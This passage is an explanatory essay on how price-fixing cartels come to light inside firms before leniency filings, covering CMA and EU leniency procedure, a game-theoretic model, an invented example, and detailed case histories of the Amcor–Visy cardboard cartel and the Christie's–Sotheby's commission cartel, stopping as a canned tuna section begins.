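# How cartels come to light inside firms before a leniency filing

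## What a firm must know before it can confess

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, share customers or markets, or rig bids. In a rigged tender, the bidders agree who will win, and the others submit high bids to make the tender look competitive. According to the International Competition Network's *Anti-Cartel Enforcement Manual* (2010), a handbook by and for competition authorities, conservative estimates are that a cartel raises prices by at least 10 per cent. Many countries ban cartels, and some, including the United States and the United Kingdom, also prosecute the individuals who take part.

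Cartel members hide what they do, so authorities struggle to find cartels from outside. Authorities therefore offer leniency, which spares a firm some or all of the penalty if it confesses to a cartel and cooperates. Full exemption is called immunity (amnesty in older American sources), and normally only the first firm to confess gets it. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has run a leniency programme since 1996. According to its *Leniency* page, the first firm to bring enough information to start an investigation pays no fine. The next firm to add significant evidence gets 30 to 50 per cent off its fine, the one after that 20 to 30 per cent, and any later firm up to 20 per cent.

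Leniency programs favour the first firm to confess so heavily for two reasons. First, its confession gives the authority a case it did not have, while a later one only strengthens a case already under way and lets off another offender. Second, favouring the first firm creates a race to confess. *Endogenous firms' organization, internal audit and leniency programs* (Dargaud and Jacques, 2015) models this race with two firms and a fine of F. A firm that reports alone pays nothing, and its partner pays F. If both report at the same moment, a lottery decides who gets immunity, so each expects to pay F/2. Because only one firm can get immunity, staying silent is safe only while each firm trusts the others, whereas if every confessor got immunity, a cartel member could safely wait for another to confess first.

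The race for leniency puts no pressure on people who do not know about the cartel. In a large company, everyone with the power to confess may be unaware of it.

### From suspicion to application

The British rules are a good guide to the steps because *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes them in detail, from the first internal enquiry to the signed admission.

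A firm that suspects it has been part of a cartel must first check the suspicion. The CMA wants this check to go only as far as senior people need to decide whether to apply for leniency, because any question put to an employee may reach the other cartel members. It recommends looking covertly at email accounts where the law allows, and leaving "high-risk" individuals alone as far as possible. It also asks firms to think carefully about senior managers who would normally expect to see the results but are themselves witnesses. More than once, CMA inspectors have arrived for a surprise inspection and found signs that the firm was expecting them.

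At this point, the firm needs only a "concrete basis" to suspect a cartel. This might be a document that plainly points to one, an allegation from a potential witness, or several fragments that together suggest one. The documents may still have an innocent reading, provided the firm can explain why a cartel is also a reasonable reading. One applicant approached the authority with only an anonymous tip-off to its compliance officer that staff were fixing prices. The tip-off was detailed enough to be credible, but nobody had yet tested it.

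Next, the firm telephones the CMA, usually through a lawyer, who can withhold the firm's name. The caller gives the sector, the dates and the broad nature of the conduct, and the CMA logs the time. Within a day or two, the CMA can usually say whether immunity is still available. If it is, the lawyer names the client and describes the products, the area, the other firms involved and the evidence so far. The CMA then grants a marker, which holds the firm's place in the queue while the firm completes its internal investigation. While the marker stands, no other firm can take first place.

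The lawyer must also confirm on that call that the client has given instructions to apply if immunity is available, and that it genuinely intends to admit to the cartel. Someone with authority to commit the company must therefore decide before the lawyer calls the CMA, which expects such decisions to come from a very senior level. An employee without that authority cannot get the company a marker, however much evidence they have. *Considering whether to apply for immunity/leniency*, by the law firm Freshfields, advises companies to work out who has this authority and ideally to decide within 48 hours of the facts coming to light.

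The completed application requires far more than the marker. The firm hands over all its relevant documents except legally privileged ones, with a statement that sets out the chronology, names the employees suspected of taking part and separates fact from inference. Together these must give the CMA enough for a credible investigation. A marker can still fail at this stage. The CMA gives the example of implicated employees whose statements undermined documents that had looked like proof. The applicant must also stop colluding, must not have coerced another firm into the cartel, and must cooperate until the last appeal is over. The CMA may direct it to keep colluding for a while to avoid alerting the others. The applicant signs its admission late in the process, usually just before the CMA issues its formal charges.

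Some authorities ask for more at the outset. According to an OECD paper on the European rules, the Commission grants immunity to the first firm whose evidence would let it carry out a targeted inspection or establish the infringement, though it can also grant a marker. A multinational that wants protection in several jurisdictions at once may therefore have to investigate further before it contacts any authority.

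### Who has to know

The OECD's *Competition Compliance Programmes* (2021) explains that authorities in most competition regimes have traditionally attributed an individual's wrongdoing to the firm. A company can therefore be guilty for years before anyone able to confess on its behalf has heard of the offence. When a court or a newspaper later states that "the firm knew", the phrase may refer to any of three groups of people.

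The employees who collude know what happened and hold most of the proof, but they also have the most to lose if the cartel is exposed. In Britain such an employee can apply for personal immunity, and if the employee applies before the employer does, the employer is no longer guaranteed immunity.

Colleagues who suspect a cartel outnumber the conspirators. The International Competition Network observes that the conspirators may be few, but many more people help carry out the agreement by sending quotes, updating price lists and booking meeting rooms. Most of them know only part of what is happening and have no proof. They can ask their manager, who may be in the cartel, or go to the compliance department. They can also go straight to an authority as whistleblowers, at some risk to their jobs.

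The board, the chief executive, or a lawyer with the standing to bring the matter to them can make the company report. For leniency, the period that matters starts only when one of these people learns of the cartel. Discovery is the moment when one of them who took no part in the cartel learns of it. The reporting delay is the time from discovery to the firm's first contact with an authority. A trigger is the event that leads someone outside the cartel, but inside the firm or acting for it, to learn of the cartel.

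These definitions are imprecise because people usually learn of a cartel gradually. The CMA's "concrete basis" is a sensible threshold for discovery, since a firm that has one can ask for a marker. The delay runs from the day the general counsel has that basis, even if the board is not persuaded. Firms also have a motive to date discovery late where an authority requires prompt reporting. The United States now requires it, under the policy described in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*.

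### The sales manager and the owner

In an invented example, a multinational makes industrial adhesives. In 2015 its sales manager for Central Europe agrees with her counterparts at two rivals that each firm will keep its existing customers. If a rival's customer asks her for a price, she quotes 12 per cent too much. The arrangement leaves traces throughout the regional office.

For example, a manager might meet her counterparts from rival firms four times a year in a town where her company has no customers. Her assistant books the hotel and a clerk approves the bill. Neither finds the trips odd, because a trade association meets there too. Headquarters sees only the total for regional travel, which is under budget.

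Between meetings, the conspirators use disappearing messages on private phones. A colleague might see a rival's name on one of their screens. The IT department could search the company's email but not those phones, and it has no reason to search anything.

The region's margins are odd. Raw materials become a fifth cheaper, but prices stay the same, although competition should have pushed them down. The regional financial controller notices. Companies are far more likely to audit bad numbers than good ones, and headquarters pays the region's manager a bonus for hitting its targets.

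Lost bids are the best clue, and a junior sales representative is best placed to notice the pattern. He repeatedly prepares quotes that could win, but his manager raises them and the bids fail, always with customers of the same two rivals. Headquarters receives only total sales figures, which don't show who lost which bids to which rival.

Four or five people each hold one piece of the evidence, each piece has an innocent explanation, and all of these people report upwards through the manager herself. Only someone with access to every piece and a reason to look could put them together.

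Suppose the representative becomes suspicious in 2018 and keeps quiet. In March 2021 the manager retires, and a rival phones her successor to ask whether "the usual arrangement" stands. That call is the trigger. The successor worries for two months before telling the general counsel on 10 May, which is the discovery. The company's lawyers call the authority on 24 May. The company reported quickly, with a reporting delay of 14 days, but it was very slow to discover a cartel that ran for about six years and that a colleague had suspected for three.

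Headquarters may also be ignorant by design. Dargaud and Jacques consider firms that collude in several markets and give each agreement to a separate manager, so that an investigation of one cartel does not lead to the others. They contrast Archer Daniels Midland, which was highly centralised, with Akzo Nobel, which had many subsidiaries. The papers that the FBI seized over Archer Daniels Midland's cartel in lysine, a feed additive, also exposed a citric acid cartel. One Akzo Nobel subsidiary stayed in a choline chloride cartel until 1998, although an investigation into a gluconate cartel had begun in 1995.

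In Dargaud and Jacques's model, the chief executive of a centralised firm holds the proof of a cartel and can report it at will. In a decentralised firm the managers hold the proof, and the chief executive has to order an internal audit, which finds it with probability σ if they do not cooperate. A manager who successfully hides the proof can still lose, because the rival's audit may succeed and the rival may then report first. Dargaud and Jacques also study Amnesty Plus, the American policy that offers a firm already caught in one cartel a discount on its fine for reporting a second. If the discount cancels the first fine entirely, managers always hand over proof of the second cartel when σ is above two-thirds. Below that, they may hide it from their chief executive and continue colluding.

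If anything, the model overstates what headquarters can do, because the chief executives in it know there is a second cartel to look for. The head of the adhesives company does not know this and so would have no reason to order the audit.

An owner-run firm has the opposite problem. Suppose the owner of a paving company meets his competitors in person and divides the year's road tenders with them. He has all the evidence and all the authority, and he could call a lawyer at any time. Discovery, as defined above, doesn't occur in his firm because nobody with the power to report was ever outside the cartel. He would learn nothing new from better audits. A new person at the top, such as a buyer, an heir or a hired chief executive, might change the situation.

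Top managers take part in cartels at large firms too. In 2021 the French competition authority fined three large producers of supermarket sandwiches a total of €24.6 million for a six-year cartel that top management at all three had coordinated from the start. It is unclear how common this is, and the OECD calls the evidence on rank "patchy at best". One study it cites covered 151 individuals who faced American prison sentences between 1990 and 2008, of whom 64 were company heads or senior managers and 77 were middle managers, 35 of them in sales or marketing. Another study, of 40 cartels, found that the people directly involved were mostly sales and marketing managers, while other authors say senior managers took part in most cases.

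The same question arises for AI developers, because a few engineers may know that a safety rule was broken while the people with the authority to report the breach do not.

Six cartel cases show how differently the news can arrive:

- Amcor, 2004: a lawsuit against former executives.
- Christie's, 1999 to 2000: a change of owner and chief executive.
- Canned tuna, 2014 to 2015: a proposed merger that opened the files.
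- Lufthansa, 2005: a compliance programme.
- Virgin Atlantic, 2006: an investigation next door, then a hurried internal review.
- Stolt-Nielsen, 2002: a general counsel who knew, in a company that waited.

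## Amcor, 2004: a lawsuit against former executives exposes a cardboard cartel

In the early 2000s Amcor, a listed company, and Visy, owned by Richard Pratt and his family, supplied about 90 per cent of Australia's cardboard boxes. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Visy Industries Holdings Pty Limited* (2007), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that set Visy's penalty, Justice Peter Heerey described how the two companies came to collude. A price war had left both firms with significant losses by late 1999. Between January and April 2000, Visy's chief executive, Harry Debney, met Peter Brown, the head of Amcor's Australasian business, several times at Brown's home in Melbourne. They agreed that each firm would keep its share of the market, leave the other's main customers alone and raise its prices. If a customer switched anyway, the firm that gained it gave up another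 customer in return, by deliberately making that customer a poor offer when its contract came up for renewal.

Rod Carroll of Visy and Edward Laidlaw of Amcor handled the details. They met about 30 to 40 times, in parks, a tavern and suburban hotels, and Carroll gave Laidlaw a prepaid mobile phone for their calls.

Amcor's chief executive, Russell Jones, also knew of the arrangement. According to his witness statement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Pratt (No 3)* (2009), Brown had told him about it, and in May 2001, when it seemed close to collapse, Jones met Pratt at a hotel and asked whether Visy would stick to it. They discussed which firm would get which contracts, and Pratt said that Visy would honour the arrangement. Amcor was therefore more like the owner-run paving company than the adhesives multinational, because the man in charge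 already knew, although Jones, unlike an owner, answered to a board.

### From the lawsuit to the chief executive's departure

On 28 September 2004 four senior executives resigned from Amcor's box business. James Hodgson, who had headed it, left at about the same time. Amcor suspected the group of taking its pricing structures and the details of more than 8,000 customers, the NZ Herald reported that December. Amcor went to court to get the information back, and its complaint did not yet involve price-fixing.

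Most of the dates come from two 2007 Federal Court of Australia judgments on disputes over documents in the later case against Visy: *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Visy Industries Holdings Pty Ltd* and, on appeal, *Visy Industries Holdings Pty Limited v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*.

- **10 November.** Amcor sued several of the former executives for breach of their contracts and duties. It obtained an Anton Piller order, which allows a claimant's lawyers to search premises for evidence without warning.
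- **15 November.** Amcor added Hodgson to the lawsuit.
- **Friday 19 November.** In the afternoon, the former executives' solicitors delivered material to Amcor's solicitors, Allens Arthur Robinson, that suggested Amcor had broken competition law.
- **Monday 22 November.** Amcor's board met and resolved to take the material to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). Pat Ryan, a partner at Allens, approached the ACCC's chairman, Graeme Samuel. Later that day Amcor's chairman, Chris Roberts, joined Jones and three Allens partners in a video conference with the authority.
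- **23 November.** Amcor announced that it might have broken competition law, and Allens gave the ACCC the recordings. Solicitors for Hodgson and two colleagues wrote to the ACCC that their clients wanted leniency as well.
- **24 November.** The ACCC demanded documents from Visy and asked to interview Jones and Peter Sutton, who had succeeded Brown in 2003.
- **26 November.** Amcor applied for leniency in writing.
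- **6 December.** In the evening the board received an interim report from its lawyers. It accepted the resignations of Jones and Sutton and ended a consultancy that Brown had held since retiring.
- **7 December.** Amcor announced the departures. Its shares fell 10 per cent when trading resumed, according to a Reuters report in the NZ Herald.

### The recordings

The press reports of tapes were correct. Hodgson had secretly recorded conversations with Brown, with Sutton and with Debney of Visy. In the recording with Debney, he and Hodgson discussed an annual price rise in line with inflation. Debney said "it's worked pretty well over the last couple of years" and offered to have Visy go first. In another recording, which Brown later confirmed was from September 2002, Hodgson reminded Brown of his own remark that Pratt had "squared off with Jones at the top", and Brown told him not to talk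 about it.

Accounts differ on how the recordings reached Amcor. Ryan told the ACCC that they came from a court-approved search of the home of one of Hodgson's colleagues. Amcor said publicly only that the former executives' solicitors had delivered them, and the solicitors wrote that their clients had "provided" the material. Both versions could be true, since the court had also ordered the executives to hand over Amcor's confidential information. It is unclear whether the executives gave up the recordings because they had to or because they hoped to frighten Amcor into dropping its lawsuit.

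Allens seems to have been the first on Amcor's side, outside the cartel, to see the material, and it advised the company that the recordings were evidence of a cartel. Because Allens could take the matter straight to the board, discovery dates from 19 November, three days before Amcor reported. Two of those days were a weekend. The board said it learned of the matter on 22 November, the day Amcor reported.

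### What the board knew when it reported

At its meeting on 22 November, the board decided to report to the ACCC, cooperate fully, inform the stock exchange and start an internal investigation. It had little evidence beyond the recordings and its solicitors' opinion of them. In Britain, the recordings alone would easily have met the CMA's "concrete basis" test.

Amcor's description of the cartel changed as more people talked. On 22 November its representatives described conduct between about 2002 and 2004. In its written application four days later, Amcor moved the start back to about 2001 but still said only that an understanding "may have been reached". By 23 December, after interviews with Jones, Brown and Sutton, the ACCC was describing an arrangement that had run from 2000.

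The internal investigation's main contribution was its interim report of 6 December, which found that some officers and employees appeared to have made and carried out cartel arrangements. The report did not establish the full extent of the arrangements, but its findings were enough for the board to part with Jones and Sutton. Much of the history came from the ACCC's own interviews between 9 and 15 December, in which Brown described the first meeting with Debney and Jones described his meeting with Pratt. If the board had waited for a complete account before reporting, it would have been waiting for evidence that the ACCC was better placed to get.

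### Why three days were enough

One explanation is that Amcor was suing people who could prove the cartel and now had little reason to protect the company. In Australia, too, only the first applicant could get immunity, and individuals could apply as well as companies. An employee who leaves on bad terms may still have the proof but no longer have a reason to stay silent, a danger that Christie's also faced with its departing chief executive.

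The threat was real, but probably less urgent than it looked. Hodgson had been making recordings since at least 2002 and had left Amcor by early October, yet his solicitors approached the ACCC only after Amcor's announcement, when they were a day late. They also complained that the orders Amcor had obtained in its lawsuit effectively stopped their clients from cooperating with the ACCC. Amcor's injunction was therefore holding back its most likely rivals for immunity. The board couldn't count on this for long, though, because the executives could ask the court to lift the orders, and their solicitors were already preparing to do so.

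The second explanation, that the evidence went to outside lawyers, has better support. Heerey found that Amcor approached the ACCC on its solicitors' advice. If Hodgson had sent the recordings to Jones instead, Jones would have had strong reasons to suppress them. Allens had no part in the cartel and could bypass Jones and go to the chairman.

Allens moved so fast that it made a mistake. On 25 November, two days after handing over the recordings, it told the ACCC that they might be subject to confidentiality restrictions in the lawsuit. The ACCC then had to seek the court's permission, which a judge granted on 2 December, backdated to 22 November. The former executives' solicitors accused Amcor of breaching an undertaking to the court. A more cautious firm would have settled the confidentiality question before calling the ACCC, though this might have delayed the call by a week.

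The third explanation, that the board could separate itself from the guilty managers, fits the record less well. Jones was still chief executive on 22 November and took part in the call with the ACCC. Amcor's representatives told the authority that Brown and Sutton were on the recordings, but the judges' accounts of the meeting do not mention Jones's own part. He described it to the ACCC on 14 December, a week after Amcor announced his departure. The board may not yet have known about him when it reported, although one of the recordings mentioned him. Either way, it reported two weeks before it separated itself from him.

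Hodgson's list of the people involved, as far as he knew, included Amcor managers up to Jones but no outside directors. The chairman could therefore support a confession without admitting to anything himself. That helps explain why the board was able to act, but not why it acted within a day of hearing the news.

Amcor's immunity application also gave Jones less reason to obstruct a report. It covered the company and all its current and former officers and employees except Hodgson and four other former employees. If it succeeded, Jones, Brown and Sutton would be protected from ACCC proceedings as long as they cooperated. Once two sets of lawyers had the recordings, staying silent was probably riskier for Jones than confessing.

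The recordings may be the simplest explanation for how quickly Amcor reported. Robert Alexander, the ACCC's general counsel, who had worked on competition cases since 1972, testified that he had never seen evidence of such quantity and quality so early in a case. Most companies that suspect a cartel have a few ambiguous emails and need time to work out what they mean. Amcor's board had recordings of its own executives, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly a firm with weaker evidence would report.

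The three-day figure also leaves out the about three and a half years that Jones had kept the secret. He was running Amcor when it sued the people who held the recordings.

### Immunity for Amcor, penalties for Visy

The ACCC granted Amcor conditional immunity on 23 December 2004. Besides the usual duty to cooperate, the company had to make reasonable efforts to compensate victims if the ACCC asked. The ACCC could withdraw immunity if Amcor's directors or staff failed to disclose what they knew and this showed that the cooperation was not "a genuine corporate act". The ACCC accepted Amcor's request to exclude the five former employees from the immunity, but its enforcement committee had already told ACCC staff to offer Hodgson and two of the others conditional immunity under a separate policy.

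A New Zealand judge found that Hodgson, who refused to cooperate with the authority there, had played a major role in the cartel, according to the Commerce Commission's *Commission completes long running trans tasman cartel case*. The dispute between Amcor and its former managers went on until 2012. The Supreme Court of Victoria found that the managers had seriously breached their duties, partly through undisclosed interests in companies that were negotiating to buy Amcor businesses. But Amcor had lost no money from the breaches, and its claim failed, as the law firm Cooper Grace Ward reported. The lawsuit had nonetheless ended a cartel in a market worth almost A$2 billion a year.

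Visy at first fought the ACCC's case, saying that its contacts with Amcor had been a ploy to mislead a rival. It admitted liability in 2007, and on 2 November the court imposed a penalty of A$36 million, more than twice the previous record. Debney had to pay A$1.5 million and Carroll A$500,000. Pratt received no separate penalty because, as an owner of Visy, he would bear the company's.

Australian Competition Law's *ACCC v Visy Industries Holdings Pty Ltd (No 3)*, a summary of the penalty judgment, quotes Heerey's view that detection "occurred purely by chance" during "quite unrelated litigation". He thought the cartel would probably still be flourishing otherwise. Nobody had been looking for it, but "quite unrelated" goes too far. Amcor was suing the former managers of the business in which the cartel operated, and any thorough search of their papers had a fair chance of turning up something.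 Visy's compliance manual, which Pratt himself had signed and which Heerey said "might have been written in Sanskrit", had done nothing to expose or prevent the cartel.

Some customers had noticed the two firms' price increases. After Amcor's announcement, Growcom, a Queensland growers' group, said the ACCC had heard nearly two years earlier that the firms had raised prices by almost the same amount within a month of each other. The ACCC would not tell the NZ Herald whether it had looked into the matter. The growers' description fits what the firms later admitted. In 2001, for example, they had agreed that Amcor would raise many of its prices by 8.5 per cent in mid-March and Visy by 8.25 per cent in early April. But two dominant firms can follow each other's prices without an agreement, so the complaint gave the ACCC grounds to ask questions but did not prove a cartel. Amcor could receive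 immunity only if the ACCC had been unaware of the understanding, which the ACCC later confirmed to Amcor.

Amcor's immunity covered only ACCC proceedings. Customers brought a class action against both firms in 2006, and an economist working for them put the overcharge at about A$475 million including interest. The firms disputed the loss. They settled in 2011 for A$120 million, of which A$25 million went on legal costs, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Jarra Creek Central Packing Shed Pty Ltd v Amcor Limited* (2011). Visy paid A$40 million and Amcor paid A$80 million, slightly more than Visy's share and Visy's 2007 penalty combined. Such follow-on damages can deter firms from confessing, since immunity doesn't cover them. Amcor also settled a separate A$235.8 million claim by the confectioner Cadbury for an undisclosed sum, the NZ Herald reported.

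## Christie's, 1999 to 2000: a change of owner and chief executive

Like Amcor and Visy, the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's together held most of their market, about 90 per cent of the world's fine art auctions by press estimates. The buyer at an auction pays the house a premium on top of the hammer price, which is the winning bid, and the seller pays the house a commission out of that price. During the art market's recession in the early 1990s, the two houses often waived the seller's commission to win important collections, and sellers became good at playing one house off against the other.

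### Four people and a price list

The European Commission's *Fine Art Auction Houses* (2002), the decision that ended the European case, traces the cartel to the arrival of a new chairman at Christie's. Sir Anthony Tennant, a former chairman of Guinness, joined the board on 1 January 1993 and was to become chairman that May. On 30 April he met Alfred Taubman, Sotheby's chairman and controlling shareholder, at Taubman's London flat. They agreed to stop competing on terms that included guaranteed prices, cheap loans and discounts for dealers. The most valuable part of the agreement was a move to a scale of sellers' commissions that neither house would negotiate.

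The chairmen left the details to Christopher Davidge, Christie's chief executive, and Diana Brooks, who had just taken charge of Sotheby's auctions worldwide. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellee United States of America*, filed in 2002 to defend Taubman's conviction, Tennant told Davidge it would be wise "to keep it to the four of us". Taubman told Brooks not to tell anyone.

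On 8 February 1995 Davidge flew to New York, where Brooks collected him at Kennedy Airport. In her car, in the nearest car park, he showed her the commission scale he would put to Christie's board the next day. Rates would start at 10 per cent for most property and fall in steps to 2 per cent for the most expensive. Christie's finance staff expected an extra £23 million of revenue if nobody gave discounts. Davidge also gave her the answers Christie's had drafted for journalists, including "We expect our competitors will read the news in tomorrow's papers". Christie's announced the scale on 9 March, and Sotheby's announced a nearly identical one on 13 April.

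Some of Sotheby's European staff guessed that the new rates came from some understanding with Christie's, and later told the company's lawyers of this "feeling". London had ordered them never to go below the published rates, to list every customer they had already promised better terms, and to report any discount that Christie's gave. The Amsterdam office warned that it would lose business to other auction houses, but headquarters still refused to adapt the rates. A management that only wanted to hold its prices might have given the same orders. The staff who compiled the lists had no way of knowing that Brooks was swapping them with Davidge so that each house could check that the other wasn't cheating.

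### Davidge's file

In May 1997 a federal grand jury in New York began a criminal investigation of the art trade. It ordered both houses to produce documents on how they set their commissions. Davidge was running Christie's at the time, and his notes stayed in his private files. His last documented meeting with Brooks had taken place early that year, but the agreed rates remained in force. *What Price Collusion?*, Judd Tully's early 2000 report in the magazine *Art & Auction*, says the investigation seemed to go dormant after some newspaper coverage.

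In May 1998 the French businessman François Pinault bought Christie's through his company Artémis for $1.19 billion, according to the journalist Christopher Mason. Towards the end of 1999 Artémis's managers decided to end Davidge's contract, for reasons that the European Commission called "apparently unconnected" with the antitrust case. He and Christie's signed a severance agreement on 24 December, and he left a week later. According to the federal judge Kaplan (2000) in *In re Auction Houses Antitrust Litigation*, Christie's agreed to pay Davidge £5 million. In return, he would give the company any information it required about its business and cooperate in any investigation.

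Around the turn of the year, Davidge's American lawyers gave Christie's American lawyers a file of about 460 pages. It contained Tennant's handwritten notes of the meeting on 30 April 1993, Davidge's notes of his talks with Brooks, and the customer lists. Christie's lawyers passed the file to the Department of Justice, apparently the next day. The European Commission could date the handover only to the end of December or some time in January.

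Accounts differ slightly on why the file existed. Davidge's lawyer said Davidge had compiled it for a meeting with his legal advisers. According to ArtsJournal's digest of a New York Times report (2000), Christie's demanded all of Davidge's business records as it forced him out, and he responded with far more than it expected. Both accounts may be true.

Christie's approached the European Commission on 24 January 2000. Two days later the Department of Justice granted Christie's conditional immunity from prosecution, although the American investigation was already more than two and a half years old. On 28 January Christie's admitted the cartel in a statement to the Commission and publicly announced its American immunity. Sotheby's telephoned the Commission on 4 February, after hearing that Christie's had handed over evidence. On 7 February Christie's replaced the agreed scale.

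Christie's was right to hurry, because the Commission cancelled its entire basic fine of €41.58 million, while Sotheby's had to pay €20.4 million even after a 40 per cent reduction for cooperating. The US Department of Justice's *Sotheby's and Former Top Executive Agree to Plead Guilty to Price Fixing* (2000) announced that Sotheby's had also agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $45 million. Brooks pleaded guilty too and served six months of house arrest. In May 2001, the US Department of Justice's *Former Chairmen of Sotheby's and Christie's Auction Houses Indicted in International Price-Fixing* (2001) announced the indictment of Taubman and Tennant. A jury convicted Taubman, who was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, while Tennant declined to travel to the United States for trial.

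If discovery dates from the day Christie's lawyers received the file, Christie's took one day to report, compared with three days at Amcor. But the lawyers had little choice about handing over the papers, because the grand jury's 1997 order was still in force and covered them. They could decide only whether to ask for immunity at the same time. Christie's took up to four weeks to report in Brussels, where nobody was investigating.

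### The argument from clean hands

Christie's explained its confession in an announcement on 28 January, which Judd Tully quotes. It said that its "new owner" and "new senior management" had recently learned of information about possible conduct before their time and had "immediately disclosed" it to the government.

This general argument about newcomers is plausible. A manager who has fixed prices risks his job and perhaps prison by reporting the cartel, but his successor risks neither. The successor can blame the old team for both the offence and the fall in profits once the collusion stops. He also has good reason to act early, because a fine in his third year will look like his own failure. A new owner has even less reason to protect the people who ran the company. One former employee told Tully that Christie's was "hanging out the old team to dry big-time".

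A new owner also has something to lose by confessing, because he gives up income that he has already paid for and exposes himself to claims from customers. In 1996, the first full year of the new commission scale, Christie's operating profit from auctions rose by 69 per cent. Pinault bought the company two years later, presumably at a price that reflected those profits. Christie's and Sotheby's split the $512 million cost of settling with their customers, according to The Irish Times' *Spotlight in auction price-fix scandal now on Christie's*, published in 2001.

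### Owner, investigation or insider

The timing makes it less likely that the change of owner exposed the cartel. Pinault had owned Christie's for about 19 months before Davidge's file surfaced, and the company charged the cartel's rates throughout. He had also bought the company when it was publicly under suspicion, since The New York Times had reported in June 1997 that the Department of Justice was investigating the art market. In its account of how the evidence emerged, the European Commission begins with the decision to remove Davidge and mentions no search by Artémis.

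The American investigation is a more plausible explanation for why the cartel came to light, but it had run for some 31 months without exposing the cartel. Sotheby's, which Taubman still controlled and Brooks still ran, faced the same grand jury and demands for documents. It had as much to gain from confessing first, but it didn't confess. An investigation alone was evidently not enough to make a guilty management report itself. Two firms are a small sample, though, and Sotheby's later told the Commission that it had lacked documents.

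The investigation mattered more once Davidge was leaving. It was probably why he was consulting lawyers, and it explains why Christie's lawyers could not ignore the file. It also made delay risky, because Sotheby's might confess first. The Spectator (2000) saw the investigation as Christie's implicit excuse for turning on its rival.

The file came from Davidge, and the European Commission thought that without it the cartel "might not have been disclosed". His motives are less clear. Taubman's lawyers argued that Christie's had bought his cooperation. Under cross-examination, Davidge admitted agreeing to testify only after Christie's promised him $8 million in severance, according to the-saleroom's *Taubman's defence seeks to discredit Davidge and Brooks*. The US Department of Justice replied that Christie's owed him this money under his employment contract and had paid most of it before he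 testified.

The severance agreement looks like more than a routine payment. In October 2000 Christie's still owed Davidge at least £2 million, and Kaplan noted that it had to pay only if he kept his side of the agreement. By then Christie's had also promised to cover his legal costs, fines and liability in return for his help. In an email, Ed Dolman, Davidge's successor as chief executive, linked full payment to candour with the Department of Justice. Dolman added that the company's outside lawyer presumed the deal depended on Christie's getting amnesty, The Irish Times reported.

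Davidge could also have gone to the government alone. The Department of Justice offered leniency to individuals, and in early 2000 a London newspaper reported that he was negotiating his own. As a former chief executive with 460 pages of proof, he could have done Christie's great harm, much as Hodgson could have harmed Amcor with his recordings. Christie's therefore had reason to pay for his cooperation even if he would have handed over the papers anyway.

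Davidge's departure seems to have triggered the disclosure, and the investigation led Christie's to confess as soon as it had his papers. Pinault removed Davidge, but if the Commission was right about the reasons, he did not do it to expose a cartel. The old management might never have removed him. In December 1997 Christie's chairman, Lord Hindlip, had assured Davidge in a memo that the company would honour his severance even if he faced antitrust charges, so Davidge had little reason to reveal the cartel while he kept his job.

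### How new was the new management?

Christie's needed its account of new management to be true because the American amnesty was open only to companies that had taken "prompt and effective action" to end their part in a cartel once they discovered it. If senior people had known for years and done nothing, Christie's would have had a weak claim to have met this condition.

Documents that emerged in 2001 suggest that some senior people at Christie's had known about the arrangement with Sotheby's. Stephen Lash, by then Christie's chairman for North and South America, had expressed dismay at it in an internal memo of January 1995, according to The Irish Times. Taubman's lawyers said that Patricia Hambrecht, Christie's former counsel, and two board members, Christopher Burge and François Curiel, had also known of the dealings. Most of Christie's senior executives from that period still worked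 there.

This evidence should be discounted somewhat, because Taubman's lawyers wanted to discredit the company whose former chief executive was the main witness against their client. Hindlip, as chairman, may have written his memo only to calm a worried colleague, and he added that he was sure there was "nothing to worry about". Lash's memo is harder to dismiss. If Lash understood in January 1995 that the two houses were colluding, took no part himself and could have gone to the board, then discovery came two months before Christie's announced the new rates, and the reporting delay was five years instead of one day.

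### Newcomers who joined in

Tennant had been on Christie's board for four months when he made the agreement with Taubman that began the cartel. Davidge objected that Christie's traditionally kept its distance from Sotheby's. Tennant answered that in his experience a close relationship with a competitor was to everyone's advantage, because it removed unnecessary competition. Taubman had complained that under Tennant's predecessor, Lord Carrington, Christie's management was not focused on the "bottom line".

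Brooks is a clearer case of a new manager who learned of a cartel and kept it going. She had been in charge of Sotheby's worldwide auctions for only weeks when Taubman told her what he and Tennant had agreed that morning. She had taken no part in the agreement and could have refused to carry it out. She put off calling Davidge, partly because she was still learning the job. According to the US Department of Justice's account of Davidge's testimony, both knew when they met that they shouldn't be there, but she felt that it would be "disloyal to the chairman" to hold back. A year after Taubman told her, she became chief executive of the whole group, and the agreement ran for almost six more years. At Amcor, Peter Sutton seems to have inherited the cartel from Brown in much the same way.

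Having had no part in a cartel therefore makes little difference to new managers who learn of it from someone who can dismiss them. Brooks answered to Taubman, who controlled the company's votes. Artémis's managers answered to an owner who had no part in the agreement, so they could hand over Davidge's papers without accusing their own boss. The advantage is also short-lived, because a new manager who learns of a cartel and then lets the next season's prices go out has joined it and has the same reasons as the old managers to keep it secret.

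## Canned tuna, 2014 to 2015: a proposed merger opens the files

The Justice Department seems to have found the American canned tuna cartel on its own, while reviewing a proposed merger between two of its members. Amcor and Christie's, by contrast, went to the authorities with evidence that their lawyers had just received.

StarKist, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea dominated the market. On 19 December 2014 Thai Union, which owned Chicken of the Sea, announced that it would buy Bumble Bee for $1.51 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Thai Union Frozen Products in Antitrust Aspects of $1.5 Billion Acquisition* (2015). The seller was Lion Capital, a private equity firm. The deal would have given Thai Union the second and third largest sellers of canned tuna in the United States.

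American law requires companies to notify the authorities of large mergers before completing them. The reviewing authority can then make a "second request" for further information and internal documents. Pricing plans and emails about rivals are especially useful because they help show how closely the two companies compete. They are also a good place to look for traces of price-fixing. According to court filings cited by the lawyers Cornell and Friel, senior executives and sales staff at the three tuna companies had colluded by email as well as by phone and in person.

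The department almost certainly began its criminal investigation while the merger was still under review. *Price-Fixing Allegations in the Canned Tuna Industry*, a journal article that uses shop scanner data to study the cartel's prices, reports that during that review the department discovered a cartel dating back at least four years. The National Law Review reports that the investigation followed the failed merger, but it also dates the start of the investigation to 2015, and the companies did not abandon the merger until 3 December of that year.

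### The end of the deal

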